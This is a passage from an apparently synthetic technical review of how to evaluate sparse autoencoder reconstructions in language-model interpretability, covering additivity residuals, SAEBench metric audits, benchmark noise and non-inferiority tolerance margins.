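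A study from October 2026 illustrates the difficulty. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, asked whether the effects of single SAE features add up. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features, kept or removed random subsets of them, and measured a behaviour, such as how strongly the model preferred the right name. They fitted an additive model, in which each feature has one fixed effect, to 256 subsets and tested its predictions on 128 others. Their measure, the SAE Additivity Residual (SAR), is the share of the variation in behaviour that the best additive model leaves unexplained:

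SAR = E[(g(S) − a(S))²] / Var[g(S)]

Here g(S) is the behaviour when the researchers keep the subset S, and a(S) is the additive prediction.

For example, suppose two features both support a refusal. The refusal score is 4 with both features, 3 with either one alone, and 0 with neither. An analyst who removed the features one at a time would see the score fall by only 1 each time and conclude that neither matters much, but removing both lowers it by 4. The best additive model predicts 4.5 with both features, 2.5 with one, and 0.5 with neither, so it is off by 0.5 in every case. Its mean squared error is 0.25 and the variance of the score is 2.25, so SAR is 0.25/2.25, or 11%.

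Ma and colleagues compared SAR with FVU on six SAEs trained for the same layer of Gemma-3 1B. They measured two kinds of mistake that the additive model makes. A sign error is a wrong prediction of whether removing some features raises or lowers the behaviour. Selection regret is how far the behaviour falls short when the additive model chooses which subset to keep. The table gives the rank correlation of each measure with each kind of mistake, over 1,800 prompt-level results per behaviour.

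| Behaviour | FVU and sign error | SAR and sign error | FVU and regret | SAR and regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a name | −0.08 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Verb agreement | −0.11 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Completing a sentence with a name | −0.01 | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.20 |

FVU hardly predicted the mistakes, but the test's design made that likely. To remove a feature, Ma and colleagues subtracted its contribution from the *original* activation, which left the reconstruction error in place. An SAE's error could therefore be large without affecting the result. The design favored SAR, which measures the misfit of the same additive model whose mistakes the test counts. Ma and colleagues also prove that SAR sets an upper limit on one kind of ranking mistake. SAR's correlations of 0.20 to 0.43 are modest given these advantages.

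The correlations also mix differences between prompts with differences between SAEs. They are better evidence about which prompts will cause trouble than about which of the six SAEs to use.

SAR is still informative for causal conclusions, which often depend on whether single-feature effects can be trusted. When features were removed, the additive model ranked the subsets almost perfectly, with an average rank correlation of 0.978 across 18 combinations of model and behaviour. Adding an effect for each pair of features raised this to 0.996. Steering was much less predictable. For combinations of 16 published steering directions added to Llama-3.1 8B, the additive model's predictions of accuracy on exam questions had a rank correlation of only 0.59 with the results, which rose to 0.78 with pairs included. An analyst who has measured the effect of removing one feature therefore has decent grounds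 for predicting the effect of removing several, but weaker grounds for predicting the effect of adding several directions.

### An audit based on theory

Most comparisons of SAEs use SAEBench, a public suite of eight kinds of test. Besides reconstruction, it tests how well features detect known concepts, whether people or language models can interpret them, and whether researchers can use them to change one thing without changing others. Nobody knows a language model's true features, so these tests are also substitutes for comparing an SAE's features with the true ones.

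In May 2026, Mencattini and colleagues tried to check the suite against a theoretical prediction. An SAE that must reconstruct well with few active features benefits from merging concepts that often occur together, as in the earlier example of A and B. Mencattini and colleagues prove that the minimum mixing an SAE can achieve never falls as the limits on error and active features tighten. They reason that a good metric of mixing should follow the same pattern.

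One test used published SAEBench scores for SAEs trained on Gemma. It compared pairs in which one SAE was at least as good as the other on both error and number of active features, and strictly better on one. The theory suggests that the better SAE should mix concepts more. The test measured how often a metric rated the better SAE as mixing concepts less, which a random metric would do in half of the pairs.

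| Metric | What it tests | Wrong order, TopK SAEs | Wrong order, ReLU SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoInterp | Whether a language model can predict from a description when a feature is active | 88.6% | 99.3% |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing features cures a probe of a bias, such as treating all doctors as men | 61.4% | 85.5% |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing the features for one class harms the probe for that class alone | 52.5% | 86.2% |
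| Splitting | Whether one concept is spread over several features | 44.1% | 41.1% |
| Sparse probing | Whether a few features are enough to detect a concept | 35.1% | 70.9% |

None of the nine metrics in the audit clearly followed the predicted pattern. AutoInterp, the most expensive, did worst. Across all the ReLU SAEs, every metric had a negative rank correlation with the predicted order.

This doesn't show that the metrics are wrong, because the proof is about the best possible SAE within each limit, while the audit compares SAEs that people happened to train. One SAE may have lower error and fewer active features than another simply because it is better, for instance because its dictionary is larger, and it could then also mix fewer concepts. Mencattini and colleagues acknowledge that their strongest results come from a toy model, and that passing the test would not prove a metric valid.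 The audit also provides no evidence about FVU or KL. Squared error was one of the two limits, so the audit did not test it as a metric.

### Why some measures agree

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* reports that squared error ranked 610 SAEs almost exactly as explained variance and cosine similarity did, with rank correlations of at least 0.97 in absolute value. This result seems to make the choice of measure unimportant.

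However, squared error, FVU and cosine similarity all measure activation error. For SAEs at one layer, tested on the same tokens, FVU is the squared error divided by a constant, so the two measures must rank the SAEs identically. Cosine similarity could rank them differently, but it shares the other measures' main weakness, which is that they can overlook a feature that contributes little variance. So their agreement isn't evidence that any of them predicts whether a conclusion survives. The comparison didn't include loss recovered or KL, which the paper describes as complementary perspectives.

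The paper does compare loss recovered with other SAEBench tests on 246 SAEs, though RAVEL and unlearning used only the Gemma SAEs. Loss recovered had a rank correlation of +0.97 with RAVEL, the earlier test of changing one fact about a city without changing others. The correlation was +0.77 with TPP and −0.56 with unlearning, which tests whether removing features erases dangerous knowledge without harming other abilities.

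An analyst can often guess from a test's design which kind of measure might predict its result. In RAVEL, the researcher swaps some features, rebuilds the activation with the SAE's decoder and runs the model on the result. The reconstruction error enters the model along with the swapped features, so there is good reason to expect a measure of lost information to predict the outcome. In their study of feature combinations, Ma and colleagues instead left the original error in place, and FVU predicted almost nothing.

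The negative correlation with unlearning may be indirect. The SAEs with better loss recovered tended to have features that were harder to explain, with a correlation of −0.66 overall and −0.88 for the smallest dictionaries. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* suggests that this trade-off explains the negative result for unlearning, rather than any harm from good reconstruction itself.

The 0.97 probably overstates how well loss recovered would separate SAEs at a matched rate. The paper ranked SAEs within groups of the same model and dictionary size, but the SAEs in each group had very different numbers of active features. More active features usually improve loss recovered and could easily improve RAVEL too.

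The three findings are compatible. Different activation errors can rank SAEs alike because they measure nearly the same thing. FVU can still fail to predict how features combine, because that depends on the model's later layers and on which features the SAE has learned. Tests of whether features mix concepts can give results that differ from theory at any reconstruction error.

Chanin gives further evidence that how well metrics agree depends on which SAEs are compared. The average rank correlation between pairs of SAEBench metrics was 0.44 across four SAEs chosen to differ in design and sparsity, but only 0.08 across four variants of a single design. Most researchers who propose an improvement are comparing variants of a single design, where a good score on one metric barely predicts scores on the others.

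### How reliable the benchmarks are

A benchmark score can serve as the outcome in a validation experiment only if it is stable. Chanin's repeated runs, described earlier for probes on five features, also covered other SAEBench tests. He ran each test five times on one Gemma SAE and calculated the standard deviation of the five scores. He treated a difference between two single runs as reliable at the 95% level only if it was at least about 3.93 times that standard deviation.

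| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Probing with one feature, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| AutoInterp | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Probing with one feature, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| TPP, 50 features removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |
| SCR, 500 features removed | 0.351 | 0.086 |

On TPP, one run per SAE can distinguish two SAEs only if their scores differ by nearly as much as the average score. Averaging several runs reduces the noise. Using a wider range of data also seems to reduce it, since the version of probing with 113 datasets is less noisy than the other version, though its more careful probe fitting may also contribute.

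A stable score can still measure the wrong thing. To check for this, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations built from known features and compared their benchmark scores with the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compute MCC by pairing each dictionary vector with a different true feature and averaging the cosine similarities of the pairs. This is the closest existing work to the validation procedure above, but it compares scores with recovery of the true features instead of survival of a conclusion.

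Probing did reasonably well. Its rank correlation with MCC, for single features that the SAE had room to learn, was between 0.49 and 0.76, depending on how many features the probe could use. It was poor at separating good SAEs from very good ones, because 16-feature probes were over 99% accurate on almost all of them while MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

TPP had a correlation of −0.03 at its usual setting of 10 removed features. SCR's correlation was +0.65 with 10 features removed but −0.64 with 500, so better SAEs tended to get worse scores at 500. Even at the usual setting, an ideal SAE, which Chanin had given the true features, scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. He advises against using TPP or SCR. AutoInterp and RAVEL need real text or a real language model, so this experiment couldn't test them.

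Scores recorded during training raised the same doubts. With 500 features removed, both TPP and SCR fell as the SAEs trained, which would mean that training made the SAEs worse.

Chanin also trained four variants of one design from three random seeds each, and tested whether the differences between variants could be distinguished from the differences between seeds and between moments in training. They could for only 7 of 34 metrics. Four of these were basic reconstruction metrics, and the others were two versions of the 113-dataset probing test and RAVEL's combined score. For several other metrics, a different variant scored best with each of the three seeds, so a researcher who trained each variant once would have reported a winner largely by chance.

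Squared error separated the SAEs more clearly than any other metric, but that separation doesn't help if the metric tracks the wrong property. In the toy experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, most SAE designs missed the true features despite having respectable explained variance.

### Setting a tolerance

Even when a measure ranks reconstructions well, the analyst still doesn't know how much distortion is too much. One way to find out is to damage the original activations step by step until a task fails.

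Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, did this with DINOv3, a vision model. They stored its activations with fewer and fewer distinct values and passed the results to linear probes trained beforehand. Probes that classified images or outlined objects were almost unaffected until FVU reached about 0.2. Probes that estimated depth kept 95% of their accuracy only up to an FVU of about 0.1. The acceptable FVU therefore depends on the task, even for the same model.

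Fixing the tolerance also lets us compare methods by rate, the number of bits needed to describe an activation to within that tolerance. Fel and colleagues tested SAE-like methods whose features are small groups of directions instead of single directions. Explained variance rose whenever they allowed a larger dictionary, more active groups or larger groups, so the biggest version always scored best. When they instead counted bits, including those for correcting any remaining error, groups of two to four directions gave the shortest descriptions.

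Whether a conclusion survives depends on the kind of damage as well as the amount. In the earlier three-component example, the code that minimised plain squared error had an FVU of 0.11 and completely lost the sign of the third component, the test signal. If an analyst instead degraded every component in the same proportion until FVU reached 0.11, the sign would still be right 89% of the time, and the analyst might wrongly accept 0.11 as safe. It is safer to damage the activations the way the reconstruction does, for example with SAEs that have fewer and fewer active features, and to adopt the strictest limit found.

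The choice of readout also affects the limit. Fel and colleagues kept their probes fixed, and a refitted probe might have tolerated more damage. But a probe that keeps 95% of its accuracy may have changed its answer on more than 5% of the inputs, because newly correct answers offset newly wrong ones.

If the analyst can count changed verdicts directly, a non-inferiority margin is simpler. Medical researchers use such margins to show that a cheaper treatment is not much worse than the standard one. They decide before the trial how large a loss of effectiveness they would accept, and the treatment passes only if the data rule out a larger loss.

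For a reconstruction, the analyst might allow the spliced model to act differently on at most 2% of the requests that the original refuses. The results below use a one-sided 95% upper limit on this percentage.

| Changed refusals | Observed rate | Upper limit | Within the 2% margin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 300 | 0% | 1.0% | Yes |
| 3 of 300 | 1% | 2.6% | Not shown |
| 10 of 1,000 | 1% | 1.7% | Yes |

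The second and third results have the same observed rate, but only the one with the larger sample passes. An ordinary significance test instead favors small samples, because with few prompts an analyst will often find "no significant difference" even if the reconstruction has lost a great deal.

The margin should depend on how serious a wrong conclusion would be, and the analyst has to set it before seeing the results. It can't sensibly be smaller than the noise in the original model. If the original model sometimes gives different outputs for the same input, the analyst should first apply the correction from the section on behavioural agreement.

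When the analyst can't count changed verdicts on the model of interest, the validation experiment can supply a cutoff for a substitute measure. In the invented example, a KL cutoff of 0.06 would reject all three failures but accept only one of the three survivors, so KL's score of 0.78 overstates how useful it would be in practice. Any FVU cutoff that accepts a survivor would also accept D, a failure with the lowest FVU of all. In safety work, trusting a false conclusion usually does more harm than discarding a true one, so the analyst should report the share of survivors accepted at a cutoff that rejects every failure.

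A cutoff chosen after seeing the results will look better than it is, so it needs to be tested on new reconstructions. Even if the conclusion survives in all 30 of 30 new reconstructions below the cutoff, the failure rate among such reconstructions could still be as high as 10%.
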